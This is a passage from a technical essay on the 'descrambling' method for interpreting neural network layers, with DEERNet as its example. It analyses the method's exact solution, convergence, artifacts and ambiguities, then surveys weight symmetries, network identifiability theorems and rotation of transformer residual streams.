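One of the scores they proposed for the speech network has a different kind of exact solution. For a square matrix W, the largest possible sum of the diagonal entries of PW is the sum of the singular values of W, a standard result that *A survey of hidden convex optimization* also states. If W = U diag(σ) Vᵀ, then P = VUᵀ achieves this maximum. Lemma 1 does not cover the sum of squared diagonal entries, the score they used to interpret that network.

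### Convergence as the data grow

In practice, the second-moment matrix is computed from a finite set of examples. If C_N is the matrix for N examples drawn independently from some distribution, and C is the average over the whole distribution, then C_N approaches C as N grows, by the law of large numbers. Theorem 1 of Sule and colleagues states that if the eigenvalues of C are all different, some sequence of best descramblers, one for each N, converges to TUᵀ with probability 1, where U is the matrix of eigenvectors of C. The word "limits" in the paper's title refers partly to this limit, in the calculus sense.

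The theorem guarantees that such a sequence exists, but not every sequence of best descramblers converges. Reversing the sign of a principal component leaves the score unchanged, so a program that chose signs at random could produce matrices that fail to converge as N grows. The sequence converges only if the signs are chosen consistently.

The proof also gives a bound on the error:

‖U_N − U‖ ≤ 2√2 × √n × ‖C_N − C‖ / δ.

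U_N holds suitably signed eigenvectors of C_N, n is the number of hidden units, and δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues of C. T preserves lengths, so the same bound holds for the distance between the descramblers. The bound comes from *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014). The original Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes. The variant needs only the gaps between eigenvalues of C, while the form that statisticians usually quote involves the eigenvalues of both C and C_N.

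The bound divides by δ, so it is weak when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the principal components really are unstable in that case. Suppose C has the rows (2.1, 0) and (0, 1.9), but a finite sample gives the rows (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2). No entry is wrong by more than 0.1, yet the principal components turn by 45 degrees. If the true eigenvalues were 8 and 4, the same errors would turn them by only about 1.5 degrees.

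In the four-unit example, the smallest gap is 1. If the difference between C_N and C has size 0.1, the bound on the error in U is about 0.57. Changing the last eigenvalue from 1 to 1.9 shrinks the gap to 0.1 and raises the bound to 5.7. Two orthogonal matrices of this size differ by at most 4, so a bound of 5.7 gives no information. The error in C_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many examples for the same bound.

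A related requirement is that the singular values of W be distinct. Sule and colleagues argue that this is "not a restriction" in practice because networks with distinct singular values are dense among all networks, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can separate any two equal values. Distinct values are enough for convergence in the limit, but the bound depends on the size of the gap between them, and with a realistic amount of data a tiny gap is nearly as bad as none.

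The strongest components may still be reliable when the weaker ones aren't. Yu and colleagues bound each eigenvector separately, using only the gaps between its eigenvalue and the neighboring ones. In the four-unit example, the bound for the leading component is about 0.07, whether the last eigenvalue is 1 or 1.9. A single number for the whole matrix doesn't show this difference, so it helps to look at the eigenvalues before interpreting a descrambled layer.

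### Equally good descramblers

The formula P = TUᵀ hides some choices, because neither T nor U is unique. Starting from the best pairing, take two components i and j, with i the stronger, and blend them by an angle θ so that each takes on part of the other's wave. The score rises by

(λᵢ − λⱼ)(ωⱼ − ωᵢ) sin²θ.

In the four-unit example, blending the two strongest components by 45 degrees adds 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 to the score, raising it from 40 to 48. If either gap is zero, blending does not change the score, and if either is small, two very different descramblers can have almost the same score.

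For waves on a ring, some of the gaps are always zero, because the sine and cosine of each frequency are equally rough. Son (2025), in *Brockett cost function for symplectic eigenvalues*, explains that in a related problem, when all the weights in the score are equal, minimising it finds only the space spanned by the desired eigenvectors, whereas unequal weights identify each eigenvector. Descrambling is between these two cases, because it fixes which two principal components go with the waves of a given frequency, but not how to divide the two waves between them.

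In the four-unit example, the components of strength 4 and 2 share the waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), written here without their common factor of 1/√2. A quarter turn moves both patterns one place round the ring, giving the first component (0, 1, 0, −1) and the second (−1, 0, 1, 0). Smaller turns shift the underlying waves by a fraction of a place.

A layer of 80 units has one flat wave, one wave that alternates from unit to unit, and 39 pairs in between. So even if the eigenvalues of C are all different, the best descrambler has 39 angles, as well as a choice of signs, that the score doesn't depend on. The Cayley transform that Amey and colleagues used can produce only rotations, but this doesn't worsen the best score, because reversing the sign of one component turns a reflection into a rotation with the same score.

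These freedoms match what Amey and colleagues saw across their 100 DEERNets, whose interpretations agreed except for circular shifts, overall signs and the phases of frequency components. Rotating one pair changes the phase of one frequency, and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to its frequency shifts the whole pattern circularly. The interpretations therefore differed only in ways that don't change the smoothness score. Nothing suggests that these differences reflect different mechanisms, and different starting points for the search could have produced them within a single network.

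The Fourier picture of the first layer hides most of these differences because it shows absolute values, which don't change with phase. This is probably why the filter looked the same from network to network.

One could remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by fixing a standard sine and cosine for each frequency and making the largest entry of each principal component positive. Two researchers would then get the same matrix from the same data. But the convention would be no more faithful to the network than any other, since every choice has the same score.

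### Comparing four solvers

Sule and colleagues computed the descrambler of DEERNet's first layer in four ways. Two used gradient descent on the smoothness score, one starting from P = I and the other from P = T. The third used gradient descent after a change to wave coordinates, which replaces A with a diagonal matrix. The fourth computed TUᵀ directly with an eigensolver.

The four descramblers looked quite different, but the descrambled weight matrices looked nearly identical, with the same interlocking waves. Their Fourier transforms all had a notch at frequency zero and little outside a band of output frequencies from −10 to 10.

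A likely reason is that P weights all directions equally, while PW₁ gives little weight to weak ones. Two solvers can produce completely different results for the directions in which the hidden layer carries almost no signal. These differences change many entries of P but barely change PW₁, because W₁ has only small weights in those directions.

To compare the results numerically, they measured how much of the matrix lay outside the band, as a fraction of its norm.

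| Method | Norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 0.786 |
| Gradient descent from P = I | 0.059 |
| Gradient descent from P = T | 0.054 |
| Gradient descent in wave coordinates | 0.076 |
| Eigensolver | 0.0097 |

According to the caption to these figures, less than 5% of the norm of the descrambled weights lies outside the band. That is true only for the eigensolver. The gradient methods left between 5.4% and 7.6% outside. The caption may refer to the squared norm, in which case the share would be below 1% for all four methods.

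False minima are unlikely to explain why the gradient methods did worse. Any pairing other than the best can be improved by exchanging two waves, and P can make that exchange gradually, lowering the score all the way. *Second order optimality on orthogonal Stiefel manifolds* (2018) works through a small example, a Brockett function on pairs of directions in four dimensions, and lists all 48 points where the slope is zero. Four are global minima that differ only in sign, four are global maxima, and the other 40 are saddle points, where the function still decreases in some direction.

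Slow progress is a better explanation. With the Fourier derivative that Amey and colleagues used, the roughness of a wave grows as the fourth power of its frequency. In a layer of 80 units, the roughest wave is about 2.6 million times as rough as the smoothest one that isn't flat. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest directions, so the search hardly moves in the flattest ones. Plain gradient descent has trouble with Brockett functions in general. *Riemannian Anderson Mixing Methods for Minimizing C²-Functions on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) tested it on random matrices, and it almost always failed to converge within 1,500 steps.

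Amey and colleagues used L-BFGS instead, which usually works better on such landscapes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how close their descramblers came to the minimum. Each method's final smoothness score would have been a more direct test than the norm outside the band, but Sule and colleagues do not report it.

They conclude that the eigensolver may be more useful for explanation because it gives the sharpest cut-off. It is the better way to solve the problem as posed, since it needs no starting point, step size or stopping rule. It is less clear that a sharper cut-off makes a better explanation. The band from −10 to 10 contains 21 waves, the flat one and ten pairs, and the exact solution assigns the 21 strongest principal components to them. So 0.0097 is the fraction of the norm of W₁ that lies outside those 21 components. This fraction is small, so the layer sends nearly everything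 through about 21 directions. That is a property of the trained weights and the data, but those directions appear as low frequencies in the picture because of T.

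## What in a descrambled matrix comes from the network

Descrambling turns the strongest directions of every network into low frequencies, not only those of DEERNet's first layer. We can use the formula P = TUᵀ to work out how much of a descrambled matrix this effect explains.

### Smooth signals from any network

The second-moment matrix of the descrambled signals PS is

PCPᵀ = (TUᵀ)(U diag(λ) Uᵀ)(UTᵀ) = T diag(λ) Tᵀ.

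U cancels, so the principal components of the descrambled signals are always the waves in T, with the flat wave strongest. This is true whatever the network computes and whether or not it has been trained. Only the strengths λ depend on the network and its data.

In the four-unit example, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, the product of any two different units averages zero. After descrambling, the product of two neighbouring positions on the ring averages 1.75. Neighbours now tend to rise and fall together, as they would in a smooth signal, because P blended the original units, which were uncorrelated.

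The rotation that best smooths all the hidden signals at once turns the principal components into smooth waves for any network. Finding these waves is therefore not evidence that the signals are physically meaningful, though Amey and colleagues expected that such a rotation would probably make them so.

### Descrambling with noise

The weights are easiest to analyse when the inputs are white noise, which has equal strength in every direction. Then C = WWᵀ, so the principal components U are the output directions of W, and

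PW = TUᵀ U diag(σ) Vᵀ = T diag(σ) Vᵀ.

This is Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper by Sule and colleagues. An earlier account of the work, *Emergence of the SVD as an Interpretable Factorization in Deep Learning* (Sule, Spencer and Czaja, 2023), illustrated the theorem by descrambling the first layer of a trained network with Gaussian noise. The output directions of the descrambled matrix were clean waves, as the formula predicts for any weights.

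For the small network from the first section, the waves are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The formula applies because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) already have equal strength in every direction. It gives a descrambled W₁ with rows (3.54, 7.07) and (−3.54, 7.07). The first section also gave an example of a different network with the same gains and input directions, whose matrix has rows (0, 10) and (5, 0). That matrix has the same descrambled form.

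The two matrices differ in their output directions, which determine how the signals line up with individual hidden units. φ acts on each unit separately, so the alignment that descrambling removes determines which signals ReLU sets to zero.

Other data do not bring it back. Let M be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, and write W = U_W diag(σ) Vᵀ, since the output directions of W may now differ from the principal components. Then

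C = U_W [diag(σ) Vᵀ M V diag(σ)] U_Wᵀ.

If the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the matrix in brackets, the principal components are U = U_W E, and

PW = T Eᵀ diag(σ) Vᵀ.

U_W drops out again, so anything we can learn about training from a descrambled first layer must come from the gains σ and the input directions V. The data affect how E combines them.

### What a random matrix would look like

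An untrained layer gives the same waves. If someone fills an 80 by 256 matrix, the size of DEERNet's W₁, with independent random numbers of equal variance and descrambles it with noise, its output directions become the columns of T, as a trained layer's do.

The gains are different, however. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices, the largest gain for this size is only about 3.5 times the smallest. The 21 strongest directions hold roughly 47% of the squared norm. No rotation, whatever data it is based on, can put more than that share into the 21 lowest output frequencies, so at least 0.73 of the norm would stay outside the band. In DEERNet, the exact solution left 0.0097 of the norm outside.

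The random matrix would therefore still look noisy when plotted, because all 80 waves would have similar strengths and would largely hide one another. In DEERNet, a few smooth waves dominate. Training produced this concentration in a few directions, while descrambling gave those directions their wave shapes and ordered them by frequency.

### Adding a signal to the noise

Real training data mix signal and noise. Suppose each input is x = s + αy, where s is a clean signal, y is white noise independent of it, and α is the noise level. With M for the second-moment matrix of the clean signals, dividing C by α² leaves its eigenvectors unchanged and gives

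WWᵀ + WMWᵀ/α².

The first term leads to pure waves, and the second, which contains the signal, shrinks as 1/α². In Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper, Sule and colleagues show that the output directions of the descrambled matrix converge to the waves in T as the noise grows, with an error at most proportional to 1/α².

In the small network, suppose that the clean signal is always (1, 1).

| Noise level α | Angle between the output directions and the waves |
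|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6° |
| 1 | 16.8° |
| 2 | 7.5° |
| 4 | 2.2° |
| 8 | 0.6° |

Once the noise is strong, doubling it cuts the angle to about a quarter. The weights are the same in every row, so changing only the noise in the data changes the layer's descrambled matrix. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (5, 0) would give the same angles, because the signal affects the picture only through E.

Meaningful signals can also act like white noise. Sule and colleagues considered pure oscillations whose frequency is equally likely to be anywhere in the available range. Although each oscillation is regular, together they have equal strength in every direction, so descrambling with them again gives P = TUᵀ, where U contains the output directions of the weights.

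### A linear network and its random middle

A second layer raises a different problem, which is clearest in a network without φ, y = W₂W₁x. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes nothing in the output, for any invertible Q. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set of weights that solve a given task in such networks. To show how much freedom there is, they chose weights for which a network's hidden signals form the shape of an elephant while it still correctly places items in a hierarchy.

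There is less freedom if the sum of the squared weights has to be as small as possible. Let L diag(s) Vᵀ be the SVD of the smallest overall map that solves the task, with L for its output directions. Braun and colleagues prove that the weights must then have the form

W₁ = R diag(√s) Vᵀ and W₂ = L diag(√s) Rᵀ,

where R has columns of length 1 at right angles to one another but is otherwise arbitrary. The task determines L, s and V. In a network that someone has trained, R depends on the random starting weights.

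Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper descrambles a network of this form. To keep the algebra short, take R to be square and the inputs to be white noise. The hidden signals have second-moment matrix R diag(s) Rᵀ, so the first descrambler is P₁ = TRᵀ, and

P₁W₁ = T diag(√s) Vᵀ.

R is gone and V remains, which is what one would want. The second layer's signals are the outputs, with second-moment matrix L diag(s²) Lᵀ. Its descrambler is P₂ = TLᵀ, and

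P₂W₂ = T diag(√s) Rᵀ.

Here descrambling keeps the wrong part of the matrix. It replaces the learned output directions L with waves and leaves the random matrix R in place. Retraining from different starting weights would give a completely different descrambled matrix, even though the two networks compute the same function.

The problem comes from descrambling only one side. W₂ receives signals in the original hidden coordinates, so a reader who has rotated those signals with P₁ should also read W₂ in the new coordinates, as

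W₂P₁⁻¹ = L diag(√s) Tᵀ.

Now R cancels and L stays. Amey and colleagues did something close to this with DEERNet's second layer, where they descrambled the link side and left the distance axis alone. Using both descramblers gives

P₂W₂P₁⁻¹ = T diag(√s) Tᵀ,

which removes R but also L, and leaves nothing except the gains. A wave that enters comes out as the same wave, stronger or weaker.

### A possible explanation for "group embedding"

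This last formula may explain the phase inversions in the middle layer of the three-layer DEERNet, which Amey and colleagues called "group embedding". The Fourier transform of that layer's descrambled matrix was diagonal for some frequencies and antidiagonal for others. A diagonal entry passes a frequency on with at most a shift in phase, and an antidiagonal entry also reverses the phase's direction.

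In a linear network, descrambling any middle layer on both sides gives a matrix T diag(g) Tᵀ, for some gains g, that is diagonal in frequency. But the smoothness score does not fix the signs or phases of the sine and cosine at each frequency. If the two gains at a frequency are similar, one choice of signs gives a diagonal entry and another gives an antidiagonal one. An optimiser would make these choices more or less at random.

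This explanation is only an approximation, because the real layer sits between two tanh functions, and it assumes that Amey and colleagues descrambled both sides. But it accounts for the whole pattern without attributing a purpose to the layer, and it fits Keeley's later judgement that the phase shifts were arbitrary. Rerunning the search on the same trained network from a different starting point would test it. If different frequencies became antidiagonal, the pattern would come from the search.

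### Why φ prevents the same cancellation

In a network with an activation function, P₁⁻¹ has to come before φ to leave the output unchanged, so it can't simply move across to W₂. The small network shows what happens if a reader moves it anyway. With white-noise inputs, W₂P₁⁻¹ is (1.27, −1.84), and the two descrambled matrices together give these outputs:

| Input | Original, with ReLU | Original, without ReLU | Descrambled, without ReLU | Descrambled, with ReLU |
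|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, −1) | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Without ReLU the descrambled matrices are an exact description of the linear network. With ReLU between them, they describe some other network.

A researcher can instead compute a second descrambler, P′, from the signals after φ, and read W₂ as W₂P′⁻¹. Both descrambled matrices are then legitimate, but to get from the first to the second, a signal z has to pass through P′φ(P₁⁻¹z), which generally mixes every hidden position with every other. This step depends on the output directions of W₁, which descrambling removed from the first matrix and which can't be seen in the two matrices alone.

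### Convolutional layers

Convolutional layers are a useful test because people can already read them. Suppose the filter moves along the input one place at a time and the units form a ring. If the filter is symmetric, the layer multiplies each wave by a gain and does nothing else, so W = T diag(g) Tᵀ. With white-noise inputs the principal components are the same waves, but in order of gain, which may not be the order of smoothness. So U = TΠ, where Π is a permutation matrix that puts the largest gain first, and

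P = TUᵀ = TΠᵀTᵀ.

In the 2024 paper, Sule and colleagues reduce TΠᵀTᵀ to Πᵀ and conclude that descrambling explains convolutional networks by optimally permuting their neurons. The reduction is wrong because T and Tᵀ don't cancel when Πᵀ is between them. TΠᵀTᵀ splits a hidden signal into waves, permutes their frequencies, and adds the waves up again, which in general blends neurons instead of permuting them.

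Reordering the hidden units leaves a constant signal constant, whereas TΠᵀTᵀ does so only if the layer's largest gain is at frequency zero. A band-pass filter blocks frequency zero, so its best descrambler cannot be a permutation of neurons.

For example, take four units on a ring and a filter that subtracts from each value the one two places along, then halves the result. It passes the waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) unchanged and blocks the flat and alternating waves. With white noise of unit strength, the raw smoothness score is 4 + 4 = 8. The four outputs add up to zero in any order, so a permutation can't produce a flat component or reduce the score below 8. The best rotation turns one of the two waves that pass through the filter into a flat signal, which lowers the score to 4.

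This lower score does not make the filter easier to understand. In the filter's original form, each output sits at the same place as its input and has the same frequency, but after descrambling, part of an oscillation appears as a constant.

If the gain falls as frequency rises, as in a low-pass filter, Π is the identity and descrambling can leave the layer unchanged. The 2023 paper states this result for every one-dimensional convolutional layer whose filter moves one place at a time, but its proof holds only if the gain falls in this way. Convolutional layers also don't meet the paper's requirement of distinct singular values, because the sine and cosine of each frequency have the same gain. Descrambling therefore doesn't determine the angle within each pair, even for a low-pass filter.

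Sule and colleagues use such examples to define an "interpretability class", the networks whose descrambler converges to the identity. For estimating the frequency of an oscillation, they say that this class consists of the networks with a convolutional first layer. But a band-pass filter is convolutional and is not in the class. The class also includes any layer of the form T diag(σ) Vᵀ with the gains in decreasing order, even if V is random and nobody can interpret the matrix. Membership therefore shows that smoothness descrambling leaves the network unchanged, not that the network is interpretable.

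### DEERNet's first layer again

In the four-unit filter, descrambling gave an oscillation a new frequency according to its strength. The same is true of the vertical axis in the Fourier picture of DEERNet's first layer, where output frequency zero is the strongest principal component and output frequency k is the pair ranked 2k and 2k + 1. The hidden units have no time axis of their own, so these frequencies exist only after P has arranged the components.

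This changes the meaning of the cubic curve that Amey and colleagues interpreted as a cube root. The curve plots the input frequency each component responds to against that component's rank. The second layer never receives the cube roots as frequencies, because P⁻¹ undoes the arrangement before tanh is applied.

The cubic shape does seem to come from the trained weights. Sule and colleagues took the Fourier transform of diag(σ)Vᵀ, which involves no descrambler, and found repeated streaks that followed a cubic. The matrix form of the physical kernel γ(r, t), which turns distances into DEER signals, gave similar streaks when they plotted its singular vectors the same way. When they replaced the cube in the kernel with a fourth power, the notch in the plot became narrower, which they attributed to the flatter curve near zero.

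It's less clear how much this resemblance reveals about what the network does with its inputs. The kernel can be written as a matrix K, so that a distance distribution p produces the signal Kp. For simplicity, we assume that the distributions have equal strength in every direction. A linear network that learns to recover p from Kp then has input directions that match the time patterns in the SVD of K. But these patterns are also the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the signals, so a network that only picked out the strongest patterns in its inputs would match the kernel just as well as one that had learned to invert it.

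Smooth data are especially prone to this. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding that principal component analysis of smooth or shifted signals produces oscillating components even when nothing in the signals' source oscillates. It also notes that very different datasets can have similar principal components. Waves in V are therefore weak evidence on their own. The cubic spacing is more specific, but it could still come directly from the signals. Comparing V with the principal components of the training signals would help, as would training the same network on the same signals for an unrelated task.

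It is less certain that the notch filter comes from the network. When Sule and colleagues descrambled W₁ with pure noise, the band-pass pattern appeared but the notch did not. They concluded that the notch is latent in W₁ and that real signals are needed to reveal it. They had also found the pattern less distinct in their reproduction than in the 2021 paper.

This conclusion has a problem. If the layer blocks a constant baseline, then W₁c must be small for any constant input c. Rotations preserve length, so PW₁c is equally small for every rotation P. The entries at input frequency zero would therefore be small in every version of the picture, including the one based on noise. A gap that appears with one set of data but not another more likely reflects how P spreads the response over output frequencies.

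DEERNet works despite baselines, so some part of it must remove them or make them harmless. The descrambled picture does not establish that the first layer does this with a notch filter. One could check this directly, without a descrambler, by comparing the length of W₁c with the response to oscillating inputs.

The same argument supports the low-pass filter. The total response to a high input frequency is also the same for every P, so if it is small after descrambling, it was small in the raw weights. The low-pass filter is the best supported of the three operations that Amey and colleagues found in the first layer.

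### The second layer again

Amey and colleagues took the distorted sine waves among the second layer's input directions as a sign of frequency-division multiplexing. In the linear network above, the hidden signals and W₂ share the directions R. The joint score that Amey and colleagues used for this layer then gives P = TRᵀ, and the input directions of the descrambled W₂ are exactly the waves in T. The method therefore produces sine waves in this network whatever the task.

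In DEERNet, the hidden signals and the weights presumably share their main directions only approximately, which would distort the waves a little. Amey and colleagues attribute the distortion to imperfect training. Under either explanation, the multiplexing does not count as a discovery about the network. The apparent mapping from fast oscillations to short distances shows at most that short distances depend more on the weaker components, because "fast" on the link side means weak under the joint score.

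The Chebyshev polynomials are a real feature of the weights, since they were already in the raw matrix. The training distributions consisted of smooth peaks at random distances, much like the data that produced Shinn's oscillating components. The polynomials may therefore summarise the shapes the network was trained to output, rather than being a special technique for regularisation.

All 100 DEERNets gave the same interpretation, but the link-side waves would have appeared in every one regardless, so the agreement is more informative about σ and V. A network's function does not generally determine these, since replacing W₁ with QW₁ can change both. Their consistency therefore suggests that training reliably produces similar first layers, at least for this task and these signals.

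### Reading the input directions without descrambling

Sule and colleagues suggest that the SVD of the raw weights may be informative by itself, because the input directions V are not scrambled in the first place. They tested this on a problem from magnetic resonance, where a four-layer ReLU network estimates two decay times, τ₁ and τ₂, from a noisy curve of the form

0.6 exp(−t/τ₁) + 0.4 exp(−t/τ₂).

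Each input consisted of 64 measurements followed by 64 more numbers. In one type of network, the extra numbers were an exact copy of the measurements, and in the other they were points on a smooth curve fitted to the measurements. Using the curve improved the estimates by 5 to 10 percent.

The three strongest input directions of the first layer fit sums of two exponentials at both high and low noise levels. The two halves of each direction followed clearly different curves in the networks with a smooth second half, but were nearly identical in those with exact copies. Sule and colleagues infer that the first layer learns the general form of the signal rather than individual training examples, and that the more varied curves may explain the better accuracy.

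The two halves should match when the inputs are copies, because inputs that always have the same value receive the same weight updates, so their weights can differ only because of their initial values. The match still confirms that V takes its shape from the data. The fits are weaker evidence that the layer has learned a model of the signal, because they allowed negative amplitudes and growing exponentials, which let the formula follow many smooth curves, and because the inputs were themselves sums of two exponentials.

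When Sule and colleagues descrambled one of these networks with its own training data, they could not recognise what the layer did from either the Fourier picture or the singular vectors. Descrambling with noise gave a much more readable matrix because, they explain, the result is then essentially V multiplied by the gains. An ordinary SVD gives the same information in one step.

### Nonlinear patterns and patterns across layers

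Descrambling can miss nonlinear patterns, which is the first drawback Sule and colleagues name in the 2024 paper. P depends on the hidden signals only through C, which contains averages of products of two signals at a time. Dyer and Kording show how much these averages leave out with three datasets that have the same principal components. One is a round cloud of points, another is several separate clusters, and the third is the outline of a dinosaur. If each dataset held the signals of two hidden units in a different network, and the components had the same order of strength, all three networks would get the same descrambler.

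In deeper layers, the formula P = TUᵀ still holds, but U no longer has a simple relation to the weights because the signals have already passed through φ. The 2023 paper therefore approximates the network near the average input by its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each hidden signal with respect to each input. For DEERNet's second layer, the approximate and exact descrambled matrices looked similar, though Sule and colleagues found both hard to interpret. On one direction they examined closely, the approximate descrambler had an effect between full descrambling and none.

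The other drawback is that descrambling can miss patterns that span layers, because it chooses a separate rotation for each layer based on that layer's signals. For instance, DEERNet could let part of the baseline through the first layer and cancel it in the second. The network would then remove the baseline even though neither descrambled matrix contained a notch filter.

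## Which changes of coordinates a network allows

Descrambling can use any rotation P because P⁻¹ undoes it before the activation function φ acts. Without P⁻¹ in front of φ, most rotations would change the output.

For example, take the preactivations z = (1, −1) and the 45-degree rotation with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, −0.71). Changing the next layer's weights can't correct the difference, because every matrix sends (0, 0) to (0, 0).

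### Matrices that can pass through φ

Some matrices do get through. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B with

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z.

Given such a pair, AW₁ and W₂B⁻¹ can replace W₁ and W₂, and the network still computes the same function.

Few matrices A satisfy φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for all z, where B is also a matrix. In a layer with two hidden units, the first entry of φ(Az) is φ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂), where a₁ and a₂ form the first row of A. The first entry of Bφ(z) is b₁φ(z₁) + b₂φ(z₂), a function of z₁ alone plus a function of z₂ alone. If a₁ and a₂ are both non-zero, these entries can be equal for all z only when the graph of φ is a straight line. For any other φ, each row of A has a single non-zero entry, so A can reorder and rescale the units but can't mix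 them.

The possible scales depend on φ. For example, suppose tanh(az) = b tanh(z) for every z. As z grows, the left side approaches 1 or −1 and the right side approaches b, so b must be 1 or −1. Comparing the slopes at zero gives a = b, so a tanh unit can only be scaled by 1 or −1.

| Activation function | Changes that pass through |
|---|---|
| Identity (a linear layer) | every invertible matrix |
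| ReLU | reordering and positive scaling |
| tanh | reordering and sign flips |
| Logistic sigmoid | reordering only |
| z² | reordering and any non-zero scaling |

*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) adds the sine function, which has the same symmetries as tanh. *Relative Representations* (2024) also gives only reordering and scaling for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models.

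In an 80-unit tanh layer, these changes produce 2⁸⁰ × 80! equivalent sets of weights, and no gradual change leads from one set to another. But the descrambler searches a continuous family of rotations with 3,160 free parameters. Almost all of these rotations mix units in a way that does not commute with tanh.

Descrambling removes the freedom that a tanh layer really has, since sign flips cancel in TUᵀW₁ just as reorderings do. For ReLU, positive scaling does not cancel, because it is not a rotation. In the small network from the first section, doubling the first row of W₁ to (6, 16) and halving the first entry of W₂ to 0.5 leaves every output the same. But the gains of W₁ change from 10 and 5 to about 17.7 and 5.7, and its stronger input direction turns by about 15 degrees. Descrambling keeps only the gains and input directions of these weights, so two ReLU networks that compute the same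 function can have different descrambled matrices. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Godfrey and colleagues note that it reduces this freedom to rescale.

They also tested the difference between allowed and forbidden changes on a small convolutional network that classified pictures with about 87% accuracy. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled units than when it was a random rotation.

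### What the function reveals about the hidden units

As shown above, certain changes to the weights don't change the function the network computes. This doesn't rule out a completely different set of weights that computes the same function, but several uniqueness theorems do, under certain conditions.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function, and neither has more hidden units than the function needs, then reordering units and flipping signs turns one network into the other. Charles Fefferman and Markel outlined a proof for any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Fefferman published the full proof in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

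The proof uses complex numbers as inputs to the network. On the real line tanh is smooth and bounded, but in the complex plane it has regularly spaced poles, which are points where it goes to infinity. For a first-layer unit tanh(wt + b) with a single input t, the poles all have real part −b/w and are spaced π/|w| apart. The spacing and real part together determine w and b, except that reversing both signs gives the same poles.

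Near each pole of the first layer, the signal entering the second layer grows without limit and passes through infinitely many poles of the second tanh, so the second layer's poles crowd around that point. A third layer's poles crowd around those of the second, and so on. The number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers, and separating the rows of poles at each level gives the number of units and their weights.

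Separating the rows can fail when, for example, one has poles at the odd integers and another at the even integers, because together they look like a single row at all the integers. Fefferman rules out such cases by requiring that the ratio of the weights from one unit to any two units in the next layer is not a fraction with a small denominator. The theorem also requires all weights and biases to be non-zero, and the biases within a layer to differ in size.

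Weights chosen at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) point out in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* that real networks often don't, because many have missing connections or no biases. They looked for the weakest condition that could work. Any such condition must rule out clones, which are two units in a layer with identical incoming weights and biases. Only the sum of the clones' outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 10 and −7. Vlačić and Bölcskei constructed activation functions for which ruling out clones is enough, and these functions can be made as close to tanh as one likes.

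Coming close is not the same as covering tanh itself, however. Their result also gives functions arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU, ρ, which keeps values between 0 and 1 and cuts off the rest. Yet for ρ,

ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0 for every x.

These three units are all different, but together they contribute nothing, so the function can't reveal whether they are there.

Ordinary ReLU has exceptions of its own. A network with one hidden ReLU layer computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each hidden unit creates a crease where its preactivation is zero. If no two units share a crease, the position and sharpness of each crease determine its unit up to scale, but they don't show on which side of the crease the unit is active. For example,

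ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(−z₂) + ReLU(z₁ + z₂).

With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, both sides equal 3. The two networks have the same creases, but reordering and positive scaling can't turn one into the other.

Deeper ReLU networks allow more changes of coordinates. A unit in the second hidden layer receives inputs that are never negative, so if its weights and bias are all positive, it is always on and ReLU has no effect on it. A group of such units behaves like a linear layer, and any invertible matrix that keeps them all positive can mix them.

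DEERNet's two-layer version uses tanh, so a theorem like Sussmann's is relevant. The final logsig function is invertible, so it loses no information. Unless some hidden units are redundant, the function the network computes determines both weight matrices up to the order and sign of the hidden units. This includes the output directions of W₁ that descrambling removes. Much of the ambiguity in descrambling therefore comes from the method, because the 39 free angles in the best descrambler come from the smoothness score and do not correspond to any freedom in the trained network.

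The theorems assume that two networks give exactly the same output for every possible input, but the outputs of separately trained networks match only roughly. Godfrey and colleagues measured how far such networks differ by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and each classified about 91% of images correctly. When the join could only reorder and rescale units, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer. When the join could mix units freely, the combined network lost almost no accuracy. The later layers could therefore use most of the information from the other network's early layers, but training had distributed some of it differently across the units.

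### Rotating the residual stream

In a transformer, the residual stream has the freedom that a hidden layer lacks. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*, a paper on making language models smaller. Before each block reads the stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the vector x by its length, up to a constant. A rotation Q doesn't change the length, so

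RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

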